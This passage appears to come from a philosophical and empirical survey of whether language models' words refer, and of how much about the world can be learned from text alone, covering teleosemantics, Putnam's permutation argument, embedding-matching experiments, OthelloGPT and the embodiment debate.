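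Lederman and Mahowald then point out that models can apparently invent names, which is a harder problem for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure and describe the person under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew paranoid and lost power in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre, but if nobody had called him that before, the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

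Suppose a model draws a sailing boat out of keyboard characters, with a slash for a flag, and names the flag "Zindle". It writes that Zindle leans to the right. When the user asks for a mirror image, the model redraws the boat and writes that Zindle now leans to the left. Both statements seem true, so "Zindle" seems to refer to the flag. But no chain of speakers leads from the word back to the flag, because the flag did not exist until the model drew it.

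Someone who thinks of models as libraries could look for people whose intentions give "Zindle" its meaning, such as the developers. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the reading has meaning because the makers intended all its readings to stand for temperatures. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a view of this kind. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team might build a model only to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds an identical model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning. The user's intentions can't explain the meaning either, since a randomly generated prompt could happen to be a request for a drawing. And if a reader's interpretation were enough, words that the wind traced in sand would also have meaning.

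Their own suggestion relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The easiest way to predict what the model will write about Zindle is to suppose that it intends the word to stand for the flag. For anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true, this is some evidence, though not very strong, that the model has intentions. A spreadsheet program that labels a new graph "Chart 7" also names something nobody has named before, and we do not credit it with intentions. The evidence is stronger for the model, because nobody wrote it a routine for naming flags and it can answer many kinds of questions about the flag it drew.

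Other accounts are less demanding. Pepp suggests that a model might have a primitive ability to keep an object in mind, which falls short of having beliefs and intentions. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks we should judge models by theories of how words get their meaning, not by whether the models have meaningful mental states. On one such theory, from the philosopher Gareth Evans, a model can use existing names meaningfully but cannot be a "producer" in the practice of using a name, roughly one of the people whose dealings with a thing keep its name attached to it. The model's talk of Paris would then be meaningful, but its talk of Zindle might not be.

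### Reference from function

In the final version of their paper, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's outputs have meaning of their own if internal states that are about the world help to produce them. They first distinguish five things that people call grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. Relational grounding connects a word such as "dog" to other words, such as "pet" and "furry". Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they are using the word in the same way. Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of information about dogs, such as a database.

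They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another, and we can still ask what the second representation is about. Harnad's own solution has the same problem. Connecting "horse" to an inner image of a horse helps only if something makes the image an image of horses. Harnad could reply that the image came from real horses by way of the eyes, but then it is the connection to real horses that grounds the word.

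Their account of that connection comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a representation is about by its function. On this account, a state inside a system represents something when it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. Evolution, learning or some other process of selection has given it the function of carrying that information, which the system uses.

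Some neurons in the visual cortex meet both conditions. They respond to edges in the scene, and natural selection preserved them because responding to edges helped animals see. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping blood.

The second condition makes it possible for a representation to be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but sometimes by bees. If evolution selected the state for detecting flies, the frog misrepresents when a bee triggers it. If the state instead represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong.

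Language models meet the first condition fairly easily, because what people write depends on what the world is like, and the states a model forms by processing text can carry that information too. The model gets this information indirectly, but most people also learn about enriched uranium indirectly, from what others say or write.

The second condition is harder to meet, because training on text prediction rewards a model for getting the next word right, whether or not what it writes is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond mainly by pointing to post-training, in which human judges can choose the more accurate of two answers and training then makes similar answers more probable. Suppose one answer gives Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other gives Sydney. If a state inside the model helps it answer correctly by carrying information about which city is the capital, training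 will tend to preserve or strengthen that state. The state then has the function of tracking a fact about Australia, not just a fact about words. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can fail to perform its function.

Grindrod objects that models get most of their impressive abilities before post-training, so it would be odd if this relatively marginal procedure determined whether their words have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, since simple animals have meaningful internal states and complicated machines may have none. That seems right, but a related objection from Lederman and Mahowald is harder to dismiss. Models that have not learned from human feedback also write text that seems meaningful, and we would need a reason to treat their words so differently from those of models that have.

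The appeal to accuracy also has a weakness, because judges can only reward what they believe to be accurate. If they all think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour that answer. They may also reward answers that are merely confident or flattering. This doesn't defeat the appeal, since a child corrected by a teacher is in much the same position, and we don't conclude that her thoughts are about the teacher's opinions. But the function a state acquires depends a lot on who judged the answers and how carefully they checked them.

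More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text prediction alone could select for internal states that are about the world, though they expect this only in limited domains. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing descriptions of it. Their best evidence comes from networks trained on the moves of a board game, and they concede that games, with their strict rules and few pieces, are much more orderly than ordinary text.

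Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory implies that neither images nor a body is necessary for reference, since text and the right sort of training can be enough. It also implies that neither is sufficient. CLIP, a network that learns to match photographs with captions, connects words to pictures, but they doubt that anything in its training gives its states the function of representing the world. SayCan used a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the model's weights, so connecting the model to a robot gave its states no new functions. They take a different view of more recent robot models that learn from acting.

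The argument about SayCan is convincing, but the one about CLIP is less so. Usually, "a dog on a beach" is the right caption only if there was a dog in front of the camera, and that seems at least as much a fact about the world as the position of a piece in a board game.

### Thermometers and mistakes

When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarized their paper on a philosophy blog, a reader, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes would not change this in principle. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, used a PID controller as the comparison, a feedback device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. Engineers also tune its internal states to guide successful behaviour.

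Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything, so this objection does not count against them if it is about understanding. If it is about representation, it overlooks the second condition. A puddle's freezing also correlates with temperature, but a puddle that fails to freeze on a cold night hasn't made a mistake. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees has gone wrong, because its makers built it to track the temperature. The theory does seem to imply that a thermometer represents temperature in some modest way, which is surprising but not obviously absurd.

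Kryszak also pointed out that humans decide what counts as success, both for the controller and for the language model. If the standard comes from us, perhaps the meaning does too, which was Harnad's complaint about symbol systems. The best reply is that selection is a historical fact whether or not anyone interprets the result. Breeders decide which sheepdogs have puppies, but a sheepdog's sense of where the sheep are does not depend on a breeder's interpretation. A critic can answer that dogs had senses long before there were breeders, whereas all of a model's functions come from us. The two sides probably disagree mainly about whether this difference matters.

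Millière and Buckner describe how researchers can look for misrepresentation inside a model, using grammar as an example. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe finds that the model's internal activity registered the subject as plural. If changing that activity to the singular pattern also corrects the verb, then the model probably made the error because one of its states misrepresented the subject. Grammatical number is a fact about words, so this would not show that the model represents anything beyond language, but the same method could apply to states about cities or animals. The experiment also would not show that the state was supposed to track number, which the theory has to establish.

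### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that sceptics are wrong to treat reference as the key to meaning. "Justice" means something, though there is no object to point to, and so does "perpetual motion machine", though there could never be one. The problem extends to words for ordinary objects. You can understand "postage stamp" without ever having considered one that is made of glass, too small to see, or only online, and you would still recognize any of these as a stamp if someone paid for it so that a letter would be delivered.

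Piantadosi and Hill argue that the meaning of a word lies mostly in its conceptual role, the way its concept relates to other concepts. "Stamp" gets its meaning from its relations to "letter", "payment" and "delivery". When credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with one. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, more important for some words than for others. The octopus that Bender and Koller imagined would lack part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but it would have other parts. People who did not know that water is H₂O also lacked part of the role of "water", but the word still had meaning for them.

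Text is good evidence about conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring these roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They conclude that we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to tell what it means, because nobody can tell from its architecture or training data alone.

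A standard objection to this theory is that it implies holism. If a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, then learning anything new about letters slightly changes what you mean by "stamp", and no two people mean quite the same thing by a word. Defenders can say that similar meanings are good enough for communication, which is plausible, but they then need to explain how similar the meanings must be. Piantadosi and Hill seem comfortable with this, since they describe meaning as something a system can have more or less of.

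Truth is a bigger problem, because relations among concepts do not obviously determine what would make a sentence true. "There is water in the glass" is true or false depending on what is in the glass. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, "water" had the same relations to "rain", "thirst" and "rivers" on both planets before chemistry, but a different liquid would make the sentence true on each. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that conceptual role may fully explain words like "and", which do not stand for things in the world, but they think such words are a small and special group.

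Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed an influential version of the theory, counted links to perception and action as part of a concept's role. Language models have no such links in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether the statistical relations in a model are the relations the theory requires, such as one thought being a reason for another, or only imitate them. So the theory supports the claim that language models' words have meaning less than it first appears to, unless one follows Piantadosi and Hill in holding that perception enriches meaning but isn't necessary for it.

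### Two ways to reject the question

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the grounding problem does not arise for language models. He traces the problem to the computational theory of mind, which treats thinking as computation over the symbols of an inner "language of thought". If people think this way, something has to explain what those symbols mean. Gubelmann argues that English words raise the same problem only if we assume a questionable theory of meaning. Language models would therefore face it only if they too relied on a language of thought, and he sees no good reason to suppose that they do.

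This is a useful reminder that a model's output is in English, which already has meanings, whereas nobody had given the symbols of an inner code any meaning. But it doesn't answer Coelho Mollo and Millière's question, which is about internal states. If researchers find states in a model that seem to track cities or game pieces, it is reasonable to ask whether those states are about the cities or pieces, even if the states don't form anything like a language.

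According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Lisa Miracchi Titus argued in 2024 that sensitivity to the statistical properties of text, rather than to its meaning, best explains what models do. If statistics explain everything a model does, there is no need to mention meaning. This argument works only if the two explanations compete, and they may not. An electrical engineer could explain every digit on a calculator's display without mentioning addition, but the calculator would still be adding. Likewise, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that sensitivity to patterns in text could be how a model tracks the world. Titus's explanation is most convincing when a model's answers follow word frequency even though the facts support a different answer.

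### What follows if the words refer

On causal-historical theories, reference is easy to achieve, as the examples of Luke and the broken photocopier illustrate. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that language models may inherit reference from people but points out that a chain of past uses doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France from Paris, Texas. Rhee instead proposes that a word refers through a "profile" of descriptions, inferences and corrections, which training turns into numerical relations inside the model.

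None of this amounts to understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the neurons that represent edges do not understand edges, and think the same could be true of a language model's states. They also suggest that these states may represent features of the world that match no human concept, since the model's training was so unlike a human life. Researchers were divided on whether models understand language even before ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

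A model might also give good answers even if its words refer to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights exactly match a trained model's by chance. On their theory, its words refer to nothing because no process of selection has given its states a function, but it would answer every question as well as the trained model. The sceptical paper *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* similarly allows that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from words that the model does not mean.

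Conceptual-role theories tie meaning to ability much more closely. A model with the wrong relations between "rope", "weight" and "coconut" means something different by those words, and it will also give bad advice about catapults. The accidental copy of the trained model performs well only because its states happen to match the structure of the world as closely as the original's do. A model's abilities depend on that match, however it came about and whether or not it counts as reference. The capability claim therefore needs evidence that text leaves out structure a machine would need, and researchers can look for such evidence by examining what trained models have learned.

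## How much of the world can be learned from text alone

Text contains many relations among words. "Hot" contrasts with "cold", "Paris" often appears near "Seine" and "Louvre", and people who write that a kettle boiled seldom add that it froze. A model could learn all of these relations and become very good at predicting text. The strongest reason to doubt that this would teach it about the world is the mathematical point that one pattern of relations may fit many different worlds equally well.

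### One pattern, many worlds

The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and not what the parts are like in themselves. Newman replied that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs, and any set of pairs counts. You can therefore give seven spoons any pattern that seven items can have by calling the right pairs of spoons "linked". So if all you know is that some relation or other gives the world a certain structure, you know only how many things the world contains.

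Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Imagine that "Paris" refers to London and "London" refers to Paris. "Paris is in France" would then be false, but we can repair it by reinterpreting the predicate as well. Let π be the swap, which exchanges the two cities and leaves everything else alone. Replace every predicate F with a new one, F′, such that

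F′ applies to π(x) exactly when F applies to x

On this reading "is in France" applies to London, so "Paris is in France" is still true, as is every other sentence that was true before. The same method works for any swap, including swapping cats and cherries, so even a complete list of true sentences would not determine what the words refer to.

Putnam was arguing against a view about human language, so his argument applies to people as much as to machines unless something besides sentences fixes what people's words refer to. The obvious candidate is the causal history of the words, which some philosophers think language models can share in. Putnam objected that a causal theory of reference is just more sentences, which the same swap of referents can reinterpret. The usual reply, which seems right, is that the causal connection itself fixes reference, not a description of it.

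The swap also makes no difference to what a system can do with text, since every true sentence stays true. It matters when someone wants to connect the system's words to something else, such as images from a robot's camera. More than one way of pairing words with images may fit the relations among the words, and the number that fit depends on how symmetrical those relations are.

Suppose you have a list of roads between named towns, and a map with no names on it. The list has roads from Ash to Birch, Birch to Cedar, Cedar to Dale and Dale back to Ash, and the map shows four dots joined in a square. You can put Ash on any of the four corners and Birch on either corner next to it, and then the other two towns have only one place to go. That makes 4 × 2 = 8 ways to label the map. Now add a dead-end road from Ash to a village called Elm. Ash has to go on the corner with the extra dot, but Birch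 and Dale can still trade places, so 2 ways remain. Finally, add a road from Birch to Fern and another from Fern to Gorse. Now only 1 way remains. (A single village beyond Birch would not have been enough, because Ash and Birch could then have traded places.)

The less symmetrical a pattern is, the fewer ways there are to match it, and human language looks very asymmetrical. The four points of the compass form a symmetrical ring, but people also write that the sun rises in the east and that polar bears live in the far north. "Left" and "right" are closer to interchangeable, though people often mention that most people write with their right hand.

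Lopsidedness doesn't answer Newman's objection, however. Only one labelling fits the finished map, but you can find the same pattern in seven spoons if you choose which spoons are linked. The labelling of the map is informative because the roads were there before anyone looked at the list. So a fair test of whether text picks out the right things has to specify the relations in the world in advance, without consulting the text.

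Researchers who compare neural networks face the same difficulty. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that assessing whether networks are converging on the same representations requires first specifying which changes to a representation count as leaving it the same. A loose enough standard would make all networks match. For instance, Kornblith and colleagues showed that a similarity measure that ignores all reversible linear transformations generally can't distinguish between networks that represent each item with at least as many numbers as there are items.

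### What true statements give away

Bender and Koller had conceded that unit tests in computer code might reveal something about what the code does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a learner could in principle get from such clues. They called a statement that two expressions have the same value, such as "assert x == 3", an assertion. Their hypothetical learner has more information than any real text could offer, because it can find out whether any two expressions are equal in any context. It succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that makes it possible to tell whether any two are equal in a given context.

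The learner succeeds when each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic. To find a code for "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first that does. It will stop at the same string for "5+3", so the string's position in the order can serve as the code for both. This sorts expressions by value, which is enough for many purposes, even though the learner hasn't connected "2+6" or "5+3" to eight things.

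Learning meaning from text alone can fail when an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues imagined programs that check whether a number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. The learner has to work out when "n < M" has the same value as "True". Suppose it tries various values of n, the largest being 1,000, and finds that the values match each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The learner's results fit both possibilities, but at n = 1,001 the expression is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. Since every learner has to stop asking at some point, none can be right about every case.

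The proof is sound, but it gives little reason to think that text in particular is inadequate, because learners with grounding face the same problem. An engineer who drives heavier and heavier lorries over a bridge can't rule out that the next one will bring it down. The proof also allows no errors and sets no limit on n. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find M with about 20 questions, because each question can halve the range in which M might lie.

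Merrill and colleagues said they had proved nothing about natural languages, though they thought a similar result was likely. Their model leaves out words like "that", whose meaning can depend on what the speaker is pointing at. Including such words would make the learner's task harder. But the model also leaves out every clue other than assertions, and by its standard a learner that is nearly always right still fails.

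One such clue is that people choose what to say next. A sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a perfect model of text would contain this information, given certain assumptions about speakers. In the simplest version, speakers pick at random from the sentences they believe. Then

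x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Take "John has two cats" as x and "John has a cat" as y. Everyone who believes x also believes y, so a speaker who has said x is as likely to continue with y as to repeat x. If y were "John has a dog", some of those speakers would not believe it, and p(xy) would be lower.

Real people don't talk like this, so the second version assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief. They have no reason to add "John has a cat" after "John has two cats", just as they have no reason to say "John has a cat" twice. Entailment then corresponds to an equation between the two kinds of redundancy:

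p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying this test to four-word sentences simply by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences it would take about ten million times as much. A model would therefore have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never seen.

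Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance on several standard collections of sentence pairs, and it generally worked better with models that predicted text better. But the pattern was the reverse of what the theory implied, with entailed sentences more likely to come next rather than less. The researchers searched books, news, reviews and other text and found that people repeat themselves far more than the theory allows, as when they explain or summarize. Between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas speakers who avoid redundancy should produce at most about 0.001%. Although the theory was wrong about how people write, it was right that text carries information about entailment, and the models had learned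 some of it. These results don't bear on reference, because Putnam's swap leaves every entailment in place.

A more recent proof seems to set a limit on all text-based systems. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, start from the fact that what somebody means often depends on the situation. If M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context, then

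H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. When the left side is large, no method can reliably recover the meaning from the words alone, however much text the system learned from.

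Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so a character may ask the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?" and rely on the scene to show who is meant. They calculated that nobody could identify the intended pronoun from the line alone more than about 93% of the time. A crude rule, choosing the pronoun in the line if there is one and "I" otherwise, was right 85% of the time, and none of the six models they tested did much better.

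There is a real limit to how well a single utterance can be interpreted without its context, but it applies equally to a person who reads one subtitle on a slip of paper. The context includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot normally has. We also can't infer from this limit how much the whole body of text reveals about the world, because one sentence can supply what another leaves out. For example, a novel may mention "the murderer" on its first page and reveal who that is three hundred pages later.

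### Matching without examples

If the relations in language are asymmetric enough, it should be possible to match two sets of representations without any paired examples. Researchers have long done this with word vectors from different languages, and in 2025 they did so with whole passages and with images.

An embedding is a vector that represents a whole piece of text. Two networks trained separately give the same sentence very different embeddings, so comparing them directly is usually useless. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system called vec2vec to translate one network's embeddings into another's. They trained it on a million embeddings from each network, with no text embedded by both. Training favoured translations that a separate network could not distinguish from genuine embeddings, that returned to the original when translated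 back, and that preserved the similarities between embeddings.

The researchers checked whether each test passage's translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. It was for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair of networks, while guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 tries. The relations among texts therefore seem asymmetrical enough that there is essentially only one good way to match the two networks' embeddings.

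The method needs many embeddings. For one pair of networks, cutting the number of embeddings from one network from a million to 10,000 reduced the success rate from 92% to 1%, though 50,000 were enough for 81%. The method was also unreliable on unfamiliar text, with success rates on hospital records ranging from 1% to 100%.

Both sides of these matches came from text, so a sceptic can say that vec2vec only connected words with other words. Jha and colleagues also tested vec2vec with CLIP, which learned from captioned photographs. Translating into CLIP's embeddings succeeded for at most 35% of passages, and translating out of them for at most 72%. With some networks, translation hardly worked.

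Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted the harder task of matching words to pictures. They took ten categories, such as cats, dogs and airplanes, and averaged a vision network's vectors for the images in each. They did the same with a language model's vectors for short descriptions. Then they made one table of how similar the categories were to one another as images, and a second table of how similar they were as text. Finally they searched for the pairing π that made the tables agree best:

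minimize Σᵢⱼ l(Xᵢⱼ, Yπ(i)π(j))

Here X and Y are the two tables, and l measures how much two entries differ. The problem is the same as with the unlabelled map, but with degrees of similarity instead of roads. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten words with ten categories of image, and search methods that returned a nearly optimal pairing often did little better than chance.

The best results came from DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without any text. The optimal pairing was right for 80% of the categories in one collection and for all of them in another, where guessing would get 10%. The experiment meets the requirement set by Newman's objection, because DINOv2 had fixed the similarities among the images before anyone compared them with words.

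This was still an easy version of the problem, because the researchers told the system which images belonged together and chose ten words they knew had matching images. When the system had to sort the images into groups by itself, the best combination of networks labelled 51% of the images correctly. For larger sets, the researchers used the correct answers to select categories that are represented similarly in images and text, and accuracy still fell as the sets grew. Schnaus and colleagues add that symmetries can leave several equally good pairings, and that a concept like "freedom of speech" may have no counterpart among images.

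### Whether models converge on one picture of the world

Both experiments drew on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024), which suggested that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If so, the choice between text and images hardly matters in the long run.

Their main evidence came from comparing neighbours. Take a photograph, find the k photographs that a vision network treats as most similar to it, and do the same for the photograph's caption with a language model. The score for that photograph is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common:

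score = |image neighbours ∩ caption neighbours| / k

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision networks using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they took the 10 other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly, and the 10 whose captions a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. They found more overlap for language models that predicted text better.

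*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that 1,024 pictures are too few. If a collection contains only a handful of vehicles, a photograph of a car will have those vehicles as neighbours on both lists, because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the vision network can find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. The average overlap fell from 0.135 with the original pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Two networks of the same kind continued to agree in larger collections, and the overlap between images and text also stayed stable if k grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text networks share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

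This seriously weakens the case for full convergence, but it matters less to the question of whether text teaches a model anything about the visible world. Captions leave out most of what is in a picture. We would not expect a person who had read only the caption "a red Volvo" to know which way the car was facing.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different fault, which is that some similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. After correcting for this, they found that most of the evidence for agreement about overall geometry disappeared, while agreement about which items are neighbours remained. They accept the weaker claim that networks increasingly agree about neighbours.

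Koepke and colleagues also reported that, among newer language models, greater ability no longer brought much more overlap with vision networks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced this largely to poor captions. Across the language models they tested, including recent ones, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge exam and overlap was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful, detailed ones. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with overlap, as one might expect, since photographs contain little information about algebra. With good captions, the overlap between text and image networks rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used only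 about a thousand pictures at a time, so their results do not answer the objection about larger collections.

What a language model is asked to do also affects how closely its representations resemble those of a vision network. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to models trained only on text and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described. They then averaged each model's internal activity over the text it generated. Asking a model to imagine seeing made this activity more like that of a vision network, and asking it to imagine hearing made it more like that of a network trained on sounds. Without such a request, one model continued the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" with remarks about where the dish comes from, and the items with the most similar representations included a Sri Lankan lizard. When asked to imagine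 seeing the dish, the model wrote about fried rice and omelette, and the most similar items were other foods.

The effect depended on the model describing how the particular thing would look, not just on visual vocabulary. Removing sensory words from the models' text reduced the overlap, but so did adding ten random visual words to the captions. The practical benefit was small. When a text-only model answered yes-or-no questions about images from captions alone, imagining the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

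Language models can also be compared with people. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had them supply the word. After 24 examples, Llama 3 was right 89% of the time. The researchers then compared how the models arranged thousands of concepts internally. Models that did well on the task arranged them similarly, while those that did badly differed from one another. Llama 3's arrangement also correctly predicted which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out 52% of the time, compared with 43% for an older method based on word vectors and 33% for guessing. A perfect score was not possible because people don't always agree on the odd one out.

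### Maps inside models

A model's judgements of similarity can match people's even if it has learned little about particular subjects. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for representations of domains whose structure we already know, such as colour and geography.

Colour was an early case. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared how language models arranged colour words with CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A model trained on text can therefore learn that orange is closer to red than to blue, but similarities among colour words can't settle whether it could know what red looks like.

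Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether such structure helps a model connect words to something new. They described small grids in text, showed a model a few examples of what "left" meant there, and checked whether it could apply related words such as "right". Small models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 extended the mapping to several words that the examples had not covered. It also adapted when the researchers rotated the whole scheme, but did much worse when they assigned the directions at random. The examples oriented the unlabelled map, and the model supplied the rest from what it had learned from text. The grids were themselves text, but the experiment suggests that a model might need only a little experience to attach its words to things.

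In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark then looked for geography and history inside Llama 2. They gave it the names of tens of thousands of places and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the model's internal activity. For places around the world, the probe accounted for about 90% of the variation in location, but it did far worse for places within New York City. Other probes estimated when historical figures had lived and when news stories had appeared.

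A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit almost any map to a small enough set of places, which is Newman's problem again. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore tested their probes on places not used to train them. The probes' success on those places is strong evidence that the model's activity contained geographical information, though probes alone can't show that the model used it.

The best-known evidence that a network uses its map comes from the board game Othello, in which players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on the moves of about 20 million random games. The network received only the names of the squares in the order they were played, with no information about the board, its grid, or the rules. It still learned to name legal moves, with an error rate of about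 0.01%. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because Othello has four possible opening moves and the network did almost as well when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity, and the probes were wrong less than 2% of the time. They then altered the activity so that a probe would read a disc as having changed colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. So the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

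Othello also shows that some ambiguity matters little. The opening position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection across either diagonal, so the lists of moves fit the board equally well in four orientations. The lists don't determine which of these we use, but a network trained only on them can play without that information. If it had to place discs on a physical board, somebody could resolve the ambiguity by showing it where one square off the diagonals is.

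Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and that much simpler probes could read the board when they used the same categories. But *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) describes the network as tracking the board with many separate rules, each covering a small region, and with no single compact procedure for updating it. A large enough collection of such rules can be very accurate on ordinary positions and still fail on unusual ones.

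For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns and usually found good routes. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them running over the top of others. These flaws became apparent when the models had to handle detours. Vafa said that closing just 1% of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

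In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues did something similar with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on orbits until it predicted the planets' paths well, then trained it further to predict the forces acting on them. The predicted forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and different samples of planets led to different laws, none of which made physical sense. The model seemed to have learned to continue orbits without learning the single principle behind them.

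These failures support part of the capability claim. A system with a patchy map can pass many routine tests and then break down when conditions change, which is when a person would rely on knowing the city's layout. But the failures don't show that the data lacked the structure the models failed to learn. Vafa's models trained on random journeys handled detours much better than those trained on efficient ones, even though both groups received the same kind of directions in the same symbols and neither had any contact with real streets.

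## Meaning that depends on the senses and the body

Text may reveal a lot about the world but still leave out what people learn by seeing, touching and moving. Some psychologists and AI researchers think this knowledge is essential to human-level intelligence. If they are right, a system without experience of the world should fail at reasoning and conversation, which it can attempt without a body, as well as at physical tasks.

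### The case for experience

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou developed an influential theory of this kind in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). He proposed that when people see and handle chairs, their brains store some of the resulting activity, and that thinking about a chair later means partly re-creating it. Barsalou called this simulation. People can combine simulations, so you can imagine a chair on a ceiling without ever having seen one there. He thought abstract concepts work in a similar way but draw more on situations and inner feelings. Applied to language models, the theory suggests this argument:

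1. Having a concept means being able to simulate experiences of the things it applies to.
2. Simulation reuses the systems with which a mind perceives and acts.
3. A model trained only on text has no such systems.
4. So it has no concepts.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reviews neuroscience research showing that action words engage brain areas that control movement. That activity could be a side effect, just as the word "lemon" can make your mouth water although saliva is not part of its meaning. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites a more telling finding, that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words. But this evidence supports the first premise only for humans. A machine's concepts might work differently, and the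 lack of simulation limits what a machine can do only if nothing else can serve the same purpose.

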